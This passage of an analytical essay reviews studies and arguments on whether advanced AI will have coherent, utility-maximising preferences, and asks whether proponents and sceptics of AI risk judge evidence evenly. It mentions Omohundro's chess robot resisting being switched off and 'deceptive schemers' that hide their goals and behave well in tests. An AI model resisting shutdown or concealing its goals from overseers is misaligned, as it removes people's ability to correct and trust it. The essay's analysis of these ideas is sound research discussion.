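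These results support a forecast of coherent AI more directly than any finding about firms or people does, but they have weaknesses. The study measured only what models say they prefer, since the models never received the outcomes they chose. A low rate of cycles can also leave a large number of them, and a single cycle is enough for a money pump. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million triples, so a rate of 0.5% would mean about 100,000 cycles.

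The measure of completeness is a bigger problem. Mazeika and colleagues counted a model's preferences as more complete if it chose more decisively, but an agent with complete preferences may be indifferent between many options. In their own example, GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" whichever option was labelled A. It chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. They interpret the repeated "A" as indifference, and treating such answers as a 50–50 split made the formula fit better across many models.

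But a preferential gap would produce the same answers. We could distinguish the two with the small-improvement test described earlier, for example by offering GPT-4o $3,100 or the car. An increase to $10,000 is too large for this test.

The same study also found a human anomaly becoming stronger with capability. The models chose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later, and the choices of more capable models came closer to *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a sum *n* months away is worth

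value = amount / (1 + *kn*).

People also tend to discount this way, which can make them abandon their plans. If *k* is 0.1, $1,080 in a month is worth about $982 now, so the agent takes $1,000 today instead. If the payments are 12 and 13 months away, they are worth about $455 and $470, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one but changes its mind a year later. We don't know whether the models would do this, because every choice in the test included an immediate payment. Still, a model's preferences among outcomes can become more orderly while its preferences over time become more like a person's.

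### Do the preferences extend to new cases?

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, and that a better test is whether the preferences extend to variations on those choices. For example, a model that prefers a new park to a new library should also prefer a better park to the same library.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They discarded sets whose order was doubtful, which left 100. They then had the model choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A set passed against an alternative if the model chose each better version at least as often as every worse one.

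Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures were not due to an inability to tell which version was better.

The pass rate did not rise steadily with size. Without written reasoning, it was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for the larger GPT-5.4 Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. With reasoning, the rates were 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues warn that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Their results show that a smaller model's pass rate can be a poor predictor of a larger one's, even within the same family.

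A model can get most steps right and still pass only 59.5% of the sets, because each set has six steps between its seven versions and one backward step is enough to fail. If each step independently had a 92% chance of going the right way or staying level, only about 61% of the sets (0.92⁶) would pass. The test is lenient in one respect, because a model that always chose the fixed alternative would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its choices changed little from the worst version to the best, so it may have passed some sets by ignoring the improvements.

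The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list that includes kayaks and asteroid impacts are usually easy to rank, while neighbouring versions of one outcome are close in value and harder to rank. A model could rank very different things consistently and still be inconsistent about small improvements. The studies still conflict on whether coherence rises with capability, and the results for newer models in Ajayi and colleagues' study are evidence against assuming that the earlier trend continues.

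### Errors that differ from run to run

Hägele and colleagues measured something else. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between runs. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.04, so its incoherence is 0.04/0.20, or 20%. A new model has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.03. Its answers vary less and its error is a fifth as large, but its incoherence is 0.03/0.04, or 75%.

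The experiments covered science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On questions where models reasoned for longer, a larger share of their error came from variance. This might be because harder questions require more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

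This seems to conflict with the finding that models choose more consistently when they reason first. But a model may reason for an unusually long time because it is stuck. When the experimenters gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So allowing more reasoning may help, even though unusually long reasoning is a sign of difficulty.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

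Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently and not in pursuit of a stable goal. But high variance doesn't by itself show that a system isn't pursuing a stable goal. A weak chess player tries to win every game, even though she loses in a different way each time. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues say that badly specified goals were not meaningfully involved. They worry that where developers do specify a goal badly, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. The experiments leave out this case, which is the one Omohundro was worried about.

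Variance is also easier to remove than bias. In a test with o4-mini, averaging the answers from several runs divided the variance by the number of runs. At that rate, averaging ten runs of the new model in the example above would lower its variance to 0.003 and its incoherence to 23%. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually can't repeat an action in the real world, though it could compare several plans before acting.

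### Three meanings of coherence

These studies use at least three standards: correct answers, consistent preferences and low variance between runs. The table shows how a model could do well on any one of them and still be incoherent in another sense.

| Study | What earns a good score | Trend | What a good score allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff and colleagues | Avoiding traps in puzzles | Human-like errors rose with size, then nearly vanished | Circular preferences |
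| Mazeika and colleagues | Choices that fit a utility function | Rose with capability | False beliefs |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Never choosing an option less often after it improves | No clear rise with size | Ignoring the improvements |
| Hägele and colleagues | Making the same errors in every run | Rose with size on easy questions, tended to fall on the hardest | Being wrong every time |

A model that always says the camera costs 40 cents always gets that puzzle wrong, but it is perfectly coherent by Hägele and colleagues' measure. We can't tell from its answer whether its preferences are transitive. So falling error rates are not evidence that AI will maximise expected utility, nor is rising variance evidence that it won't.

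The coherence theorems are about preferences and beliefs, so the studies by Mazeika et al. and Ajayi et al. are the most relevant to them. Variance matters more for predicting whether a system will carry out a long plan successfully. An agent could have preferences that satisfy every axiom and still be too unreliable to get what it wants.

### Coherence as a design choice

All these trends were observed in models that developers mostly weren't training to satisfy the axioms. Consistency has sometimes improved as a side effect of other training, but developers can also train for it directly.

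Andrews proposes penalising violations of the axioms directly. A program invents choice problems, the model answers them in a fixed role, and the program calculates how far the answers are from satisfying the axioms. In the simplest version, training would then minimise

task error + λ × violation,

where λ sets how much consistency matters relative to the task. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the program only compares the model's answers with one another. Andrews suggests having a second model look for problems on which the first contradicts itself. Penalising contradictory answers to different wordings of a problem would also train against framing effects.

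One of his proposed tests covers beliefs and preferences together. Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on rain tickets, which pay $1 if it rains, and dry tickets, which pay $1 if it doesn't. When both cost $1, it buys six rain tickets and four dry ones. When dry tickets cost $2 and rain tickets still cost $1, it buys two rain tickets and four dry ones. (The prices are unrealistic, but that doesn't matter for the test.) If the agent doesn't like risk for its own sake, the first purchase implies that it thinks rain is at least as likely as not, and the second implies that it thinks rain is less likely than not. These purchases pass the test of revealed preference described earlier, but no single set of probabilities and utilities for money explains both.

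If training removed every violation, some set of beliefs and preferences would explain all the answers the program had collected. Andrews stresses that those beliefs and preferences could be terrible. Developers would also have to choose which axioms to enforce. For instance, expected utility theory rules out ambiguity aversion, which some people consider a reasonable response to real uncertainty and which weaker sets of axioms permit.

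Andrews proposes training a model in this way but doesn't report having done it. Related methods have worked, however. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained language models on text the models had generated, and the models' degrees of belief gradually came to obey the rules of probability. Andrews reports that the Bayesian training in Qiu and colleagues' *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026) greatly improved models that had at first failed to apply Bayes' rule correctly.

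Training can change what a model prefers as well as how consistent its preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and report that the training reduced its political bias and carried over to new scenarios.

If developers can train for coherence, forecasts based on the theorems no longer need the premise that losses will force AI systems to become coherent. But a developer can instead train a system to have preferential gaps, as Thornley suggests. The theorems describe what follows from either decision but don't predict which one the developer will make.

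Forecasts based on human anomalies have the same problem. A bank building an AI financial adviser would probably pay to remove framing effects, while a market research company simulating shoppers would pay to keep them. Both could start from the same base model. Evidence that people are susceptible to framing might help predict how that base model behaves, but a forecast based on it would be wrong about one of the two products.

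A forecast about a future system is partly a forecast about what its developers will want, test for and pay to fix. Findings about people and firms may be more useful for predicting what developers will do than for predicting the system's own choices, because developers are people working in firms.

### How far behind are the tests?

None of the four studies of trends tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026 (AFP), or Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched later that month (Reuters). Hagendorff and colleagues stopped at GPT-4, which came out three and a half years before Astra. *Utility Engineering* covers models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, all from 2025. Ajayi and colleagues came closest, with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was about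 seven months old when Astra appeared.

A result may stop holding within seven months. The rate of human-like errors fell from 80% in davinci-003 to 15% in ChatGPT-3.5, and one further round of training separated the two models. The age of a result matters less than whether developers have since changed something it depended on, and they often don't disclose enough for outsiders to know.

Before each new model is released, researchers could write down which findings from older models they expect to persist and why, then test those predictions on the new model. Over many releases, this would build a record of how well results carry over, like the one toxicologists have for substances tested in both animals and people. Researchers might find, for example, that cycles in preferences usually persist from one model to the next but errors on puzzles usually don't.

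Such a record would be most useful for predicting the next model. Suppose a certain kind of finding has an 80% chance of surviving each new generation, independently of what happens in other generations. Its chance of surviving four generations is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Even this figure assumes that developers change their methods no more than they did while researchers were compiling the record.

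## Do the two sides of the AI risk debate apply the same standard?

Nobody has recorded how often findings about people hold for AI systems, so anyone who writes about the dangers of AI has to decide which findings to use. Proponents and sceptics are both accused of closely examining only the findings they dislike. To show that a particular author does this, we need one passage where the author sets a finding aside for a general reason, and another where the author relies on a finding that the same reason would exclude.

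### What Omohundro and Yudkowsky say about people

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, said that the rational agent of economic theory is "not a very good model for human behavior", but he expected the theory to describe AI much better. He gave the example of a male bird that mistook its reflection in his family's car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, the males that ignored them would have left more offspring. Omohundro concluded that evolution removes irrational behaviour only in situations that arise, whereas a self-improving AI would look for its own weaknesses in advance and remove them.

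This is the right kind of reason, because it gives a cause of human irrationality and explains why an AI system might lack it. It is less clear that the reason is true. Omohundro said that people behave irrationally "always in situations that didn't occur much during our evolution". But people also discount the future in ways that make them abandon their plans, and our ancestors must often have chosen between eating food now and saving it for later.

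Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which made the argument well known, calls the tendencies it predicts "drives" because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so designers could prevent them. In the talk based on the paper, Omohundro also said that a system would remove its irrationalities only if this did not take too many resources. But he stated the theorem without that condition, saying that "any agent must behave as if it maximizes the expected utility" or be open to exploitation.

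Yudkowsky discusses human irrationality in more detail in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. His main example is a version of the Allais paradox, another case of the certainty effect. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. But if we halve both chances, most prefer the 45% chance of $5 million to the 50% chance of $1 million.

To show what this might cost, Yudkowsky imagines a coin toss and a switch with two settings, A and B. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, A pays $1 million and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. Before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to switch from A to B. If the coin then lands tails, A guarantees $1 million, and she pays another penny to switch back.

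He recommends that she compare what the first million would add to her life with what the next four would add. If these amounts are *u* and *d*, the gamble is better when

0.9 × (*u* + *d*) > *u*, or *d* > *u*/9.

Whichever way this comes out, she should choose the $5 million gamble in both cases or in neither.

Yudkowsky treats the usual answers as a mistake that people can correct. He says that if we couldn't see an advanced machine "visibly running around in circles", expected utility would be the obvious candidate for how it would look to us, "at least approximately". This conditional claim doesn't depend on ignoring evidence about people, and he doesn't argue that AI will avoid the mistake because it isn't human.

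The essay does overstate its case elsewhere. Yudkowsky writes that failing to fit expected utility "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies", but says in a footnote that he has offered only "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". Agents with preferential gaps are counterexamples to the "always". The appendix to Thornley's post quotes this essay and similar claims from several other texts. These quotations show that proponents have often overstated what the theorems prove, which is a different fault from applying a double standard.

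### What the sceptics accept

Sohl-Dickstein doubts that advanced AI will pursue one goal consistently, partly because people don't. He also notes that when language models misbehave, they almost never seem to be pursuing another clear goal, and that small changes in the prompt can change what they do. He thinks complexity might explain the inconsistency of both people and language models. Acting only to maximise a utility function is a strong constraint on behaviour, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and so more complex.

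Sohl-Dickstein's survey was more careful than its small size suggests. He had volunteers list 60 machine learning models, organisms, people and institutions, then had others rank all 60 by either intelligence or coherence, but not both. He didn't tell the volunteers what he expected to find. Within each category, entities ranked as smarter tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the raters often disagreed about which entities were coherent, and Sohl-Dickstein warned that they may have understood the question differently.

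Raters also judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might keep animals coherent, because extra intelligence persists only if it helps them survive and reproduce. If he is right, people's coherence is a poor guide to how coherent an AI system will be, even if greater intelligence makes both less coherent.

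In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 discussion paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, the economist Wim Naudé agrees with Omohundro that AI will resemble the rational agent of economic theory more than people do, but concludes that there is little danger.

Naudé borrows the idea of a *small world* from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, an agent can consider every possible outcome before it acts, whereas in a large world it must leave some decisions until they arise. Savage thought his theory of rational choice suited small worlds and was less useful in large ones. Naudé argues that AI systems built on this theory are therefore confined to small worlds, such as running a chatbot or a search engine, and that "there is no real alignment problem" when we look at present AI in this way. He accepts that such systems raise safety problems.

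The conclusion doesn't follow, because a machine can act in situations that the theory used to build it doesn't cover. Suppose a company builds an agent to choose among ten prices for a product, and also lets it email customers. The designers may have considered only ten outcomes, but an email can mislead a customer in ways they didn't foresee. The agent is then acting in a large world with a small-world model, which seems more dangerous than acting only in the small world.

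Sohl-Dickstein relies on a general impression of how people behave, and Naudé thinks experiments on preference reversals, the endowment effect and framing are a poor guide to AI. Neither sceptic draws conclusions about AI from these experiments, so the charge that sceptics accept the behavioural anomalies but reject the theorems describes both poorly.

### Newer work and mixed positions

By 2026 Sohl-Dickstein and others had replaced the survey with direct tests of language models, the sort of measurement he had asked for in 2023. A summary of the study (Hägele et al.) on Anthropic's research blog says that AI might "fail in the same way that humans often fail", but the study's evidence comes from the models' own errors.

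*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the study "basically assumes away the possibility of deceptive schemers", meaning systems that hide their real goals. A scheming system might behave well in tests, or make ordinary mistakes, so such tests provide little evidence about scheming. But anyone who raises this possibility should say what would count as evidence against it. Otherwise both consistent and inconsistent errors would be compatible with a hidden goal, and no test could provide evidence either way.

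Mazeika and colleagues treated the growing coherence of models' preferences as a safety problem, but they also published the evidence that models' discounting was becoming more like people's.

Many people in this debate don't clearly belong to either camp. Rohin Shah, Thornley and Grace all criticise coherence arguments without concluding that the risk is small. Shah is an AI safety researcher who argued that coherence arguments don't entail goal-directed behaviour, and Sohl-Dickstein thanks him for comments on a draft of the 2023 essay. Thornley wants to design AI systems that won't resist being shut down. Grace writes on her page for AI Impacts that she still expects some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

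Similarly, someone can reject a sceptic's evidence without being very worried. The commenter on Jakub's notes about the hot mess theory who found the comparison with animals unconvincing put the probability of an AI catastrophe between 0.1% and 10%.

### The same criteria for both findings

The table applies the seven criteria to two forecasts. The first, based on the coherence theorems, is that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. The second, based on people's inconsistent choices, is that advanced AI will also choose inconsistently.

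| Criterion | Coherence theorems | Behavioural anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact finding and target | Unmet: the theorems are exact, but "sufficiently powerful AI" is not | Unmet: "people are inconsistent" is vague, and so is the target |
| 2. Known cause in the source | Met: the proofs show how the conclusions follow from the axioms | Unknown: several explanations survive for most anomalies |
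| 3. Same cause, or premises hold, in the target | Unknown: nobody can yet test a future system's preferences | Unknown: training might or might not supply substitutes for the human causes |
| 4. Search for critical disanalogies | Unknown: critics found a likely one, preferential gaps, but can't check future systems for them | Unknown: a likely one is retraining, but we don't know which anomalies developers will remove |
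| 5. Measure means the same in both | Unmet: rewording the prices lowered GPT-3.5's consistency scores | Unmet: a model can match people's answers without responding to what changed them |
| 6. Conclusion no stronger than its support | Unmet: "any agent must" should be "any agent that satisfies the axioms must" | Unmet: people show that an intelligent agent can be inconsistent, not that AI probably will be |
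| 7. Adds to the direct evidence | Met: they show what consistent preferences would imply for choices nobody has tested | Unknown: nobody has compared forecasts made with and without the human results |

A narrower argument would get different verdicts. If someone predicts that a particular shopping agent will ask more to sell a mug than it would pay to buy one, the prediction meets the first criterion, and a researcher could run experiments to determine whether it meets the third and fifth. A forecast that begins "if the system satisfies the axioms" meets the sixth.

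The theorems do better on the second criterion because a proof shows exactly what its conclusion depends on. We can therefore be more confident about what follows from the axioms than about what causes the endowment effect. But this doesn't justify more confidence on the third criterion, because both forecasts depend on facts about systems that don't exist yet. Someone who says we can't assume a future system will share the causes of human error should also say we can't assume it will have complete preferences.

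### "AI is not like humans"

Omohundro doesn't treat human irrationality as a guide to how AI will behave, but he sometimes uses people as evidence for his predictions about AI. In the 2008 talk, he called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature", citing "the human self-improvement industry", which was then worth $8 billion. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that some people want to improve themselves and others don't. If the first group supports Omohundro's thesis, the second should count against it.

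The author also argued that Omohundro must assume either that superintelligent AI systems would have different motives from many people, or that those people would develop the same drives if they became superintelligent. The author thought this assumption might be true, but found no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

This is a case of uneven treatment, but a small one. Omohundro's main argument is that a system with almost any goal can achieve more of it by improving itself. He would probably have made the same forecast with the same confidence if the self-help industry did not exist. The industry is therefore an illustration, and removing it would not weaken the argument.

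He makes similar comparisons with companies. In the 2007 talk, he described profit-maximising American corporations as analogues of AI systems whose only goal is to acquire more, and mentioned a documentary whose conclusion is that many companies behave like sociopaths. This comparison is consistent with what he says about individuals, even though companies are made up of people. A company can pursue profit more steadily than its employees pursue anything, because it has rules and can replace employees. The comparison would need evidence that those rules have a counterpart in AI.

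Naudé argues most explicitly from the fact that AI isn't human. He discusses the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer known odds to unknown ones, and mentions a suggestion to screen people for rationality before applying expected utility theory to them. With AI, he says, this screening happens automatically through the "selection of AI agents who are not human, to begin with".

But the fact that a system isn't human doesn't show that it lacks a particular human anomaly. In Tak and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B showed the anomaly Naudé was discussing but little loss aversion, whereas his general reason would have led us to expect neither anomaly.

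He also says in favour of expected utility theory that researchers have applied it to "decision-making in other primates, not only humans". AI systems aren't primates either, but the two passages don't conflict, because he uses the primate research to explain why the theory has been successful enough for AI researchers to adopt it, not to show that an AI system obeys it.

A more serious problem is that Naudé seems to change which AI systems he is talking about. To explain why AI will lose its biases, he cites Omohundro and says that present methods such as deep learning produce "self-improving systems" because they learn. Later, to explain why there is no urgent danger, he says that the alignment problem would arise if AI could improve itself recursively, "something which it cannot do at present".

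Present systems might be called self-improving because training improves them, even though it doesn't enable them to redesign themselves. That would make these passages consistent, but Omohundro's argument is about systems that do redesign themselves. Such a system examines its own structure, looks for every possible weakness and decides what to change. A model that adjusts its weights to make fewer errors on its training examples does none of this, and may keep any bias that doesn't increase those errors. Naudé can apply Omohundro's argument to future systems that redesign themselves, but he can't use it to show that present systems will lose their biases while also arguing that present systems are safe because they can't redesign themselves.

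Naudé's later work, *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023), doesn't depend on this step. It proposes using economic decision theory to help with problems such as instrumental goals, which a system pursues as a means to something else. The theory can help engineers design a system even if no system satisfies it automatically.

### "Real agents are incoherent"

Some sceptics object that fears about AI project human motives onto machines. *The Selfish Machine* attributes a version of this objection to the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. On this view, people want power and dominance because natural selection favoured those who did, but AI doesn't come from natural selection, so we have no reason to expect it to have the same drives, however intelligent it becomes.

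A sceptic might argue that AI will be inconsistent because people are, but deny that human ambition will carry over to AI. She would need to show that inconsistency has a cause that AI shares, while ambition comes from natural selection. Complexity would be such a cause if Sohl-Dickstein is right that complex systems are hard to control, since that claim applies to any complex system, evolved or not.

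His essay contains no complaint about anthropomorphism, and the summary of Zador and LeCun's argument doesn't appeal to human inconsistency. The two arguments would be in tension only for someone who held both without explaining the difference. Combining claims from two members of a camp doesn't show that either of them applies a double standard.

The objection about human motives also only partly succeeds. Omohundro's claim that a badly designed chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" sounds like a projection, but the robot in his argument resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off, which doesn't require fear or ambition. Someone who rejects the argument has to deny either that the robot would care about future games in this way or that it could work out how being switched off would affect them.

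If people count as evidence about AI, so does what they have managed to do despite being inconsistent. One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a forum copy of Sohl-Dickstein's essay, took the essay's reasoning to imply that powerful agents can't harm weaker ones, because the powerful ones are less coherent. Human history refutes that claim, since people have exterminated many species, including some that the raters might well have called more coherent than us.

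But Sohl-Dickstein didn't claim this, and he discussed the possibility that intelligence makes an agent less coherent and more effective. He suggested that

effective capability ≈ total capability × share used coherently.

For example, an agent with a total capability of 10 that uses 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8. One with a capability of 100 that uses only 30% coherently has an effective capability of 30, nearly four times as much, although it wastes much more. Sohl-Dickstein proposed measuring effective capability directly. He also used human evidence where it didn't help his argument, saying that people may make themselves more coherent by forming organisations with a mission, and that intelligent machines might find a way to do the same.

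He is less even-handed about long arguments. He gives the misaligned superintelligence little credence because it relies on "a dependency chain of untested assumptions", which is a fair objection to any detailed forecast. But he also says that misalignment through incoherence "seems the type of misalignment more likely to happen in practice". This forecast also assumes that the raters were measuring coherence, that the pattern continues beyond human intelligence, and that developers won't train the incoherence away. He acknowledges that he could be wrong about the first two. Still, doubts about one long argument are not by themselves evidence for a rival forecast.

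### When different treatment is fair

Omohundro and Sohl-Dickstein could both be right about the systems they had in mind. Omohundro described a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself, while Sohl-Dickstein had observed the language models of 2023, which could not. One could reasonably expect the first to become more coherent and the second to be erratic. Without a reason to think the two kinds of system are alike in the relevant ways, it would be unfair to use the behaviour of language models to dismiss forecasts about self-modifying machines, or to use Omohundro's argument to predict how a chatbot will answer a question about pizza.

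The date of a claim also matters. Naudé wrote in November 2022 that AI consisted of highly specialised systems. A few years later, researchers could ask a single model about kayaks, cars and global poverty, and companies were connecting models to tools and payment accounts. His claim that AI operates in small worlds may have described many systems reasonably well in 2022, but anyone who repeats it now would have to show that it still holds. The same applies to anyone who cites the erratic language models of 2023 as evidence about current ones.

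It is fair to demand different evidence for a theorem than for an experiment, so proponents can accept both the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem and the evidence that people violate its axioms without contradicting themselves. But if they say that AI will satisfy the axioms because competition punishes agents that don't, they should explain why competition would affect AI more than it has affected people and firms.

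The commenter on Jakub's notes who rejected the comparison with animals could be accused of a double standard only if they also appealed to natural selection among animals, which the comment does not do. Someone can consistently reject the comparison and still expect AI systems to be coherent because developers will train for it.

### How people judge findings they dislike

Psychologists have good evidence that people are harder on research that contradicts their views. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates before and after states changed their laws, and the other compared neighbouring states with different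 laws. The experimenters swapped the two studies' results for half the students, so that neither method always supported deterrence.

Both groups thought the study supporting their own view was more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used. They also reported that reading the mixed evidence had made them more confident in what they already believed.

Later research supports the first result better than the second. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, again found that people preferred the evidence on their side. People also said their attitudes had become more extreme, but directly comparing their attitudes before and after reading didn't show this. Ditto and colleagues (2019), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments on political beliefs and found that liberals and conservatives favoured information that supported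 their views to a similar degree.

Scientific training doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found that scientists rated a study's quality more highly when its results agreed with their beliefs. The participants included parapsychologists and their critics, who, like the two sides of the AI debate, had argued about the same evidence for years. Some of this difference in ratings may be reasonable, since a surprising result is more likely to come from a flawed study, as long as readers don't count their prior confidence twice.

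These findings are about people, as are the claims about proponents and sceptics, so applying the findings to the AI debate is much easier to justify than applying them to a language model. They make it likely that some people on both sides judge evidence unevenly, but they can't show that Omohundro or Sohl-Dickstein did so in a particular passage.

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, tested two ways of reducing the bias. Telling people to be as objective as possible made little difference. It helped much more to have them ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

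Suppose the 11 raters in Sohl-Dickstein's survey had ranked smarter entities as more coherent. To be consistent, a proponent who now dismisses the survey because the raters were few, knew the author and disagreed about what coherence meant would have to dismiss that result too. A sceptic who now cites the survey would have to decide whether 11 people's rankings were enough reason to expect a single-minded superintelligence.
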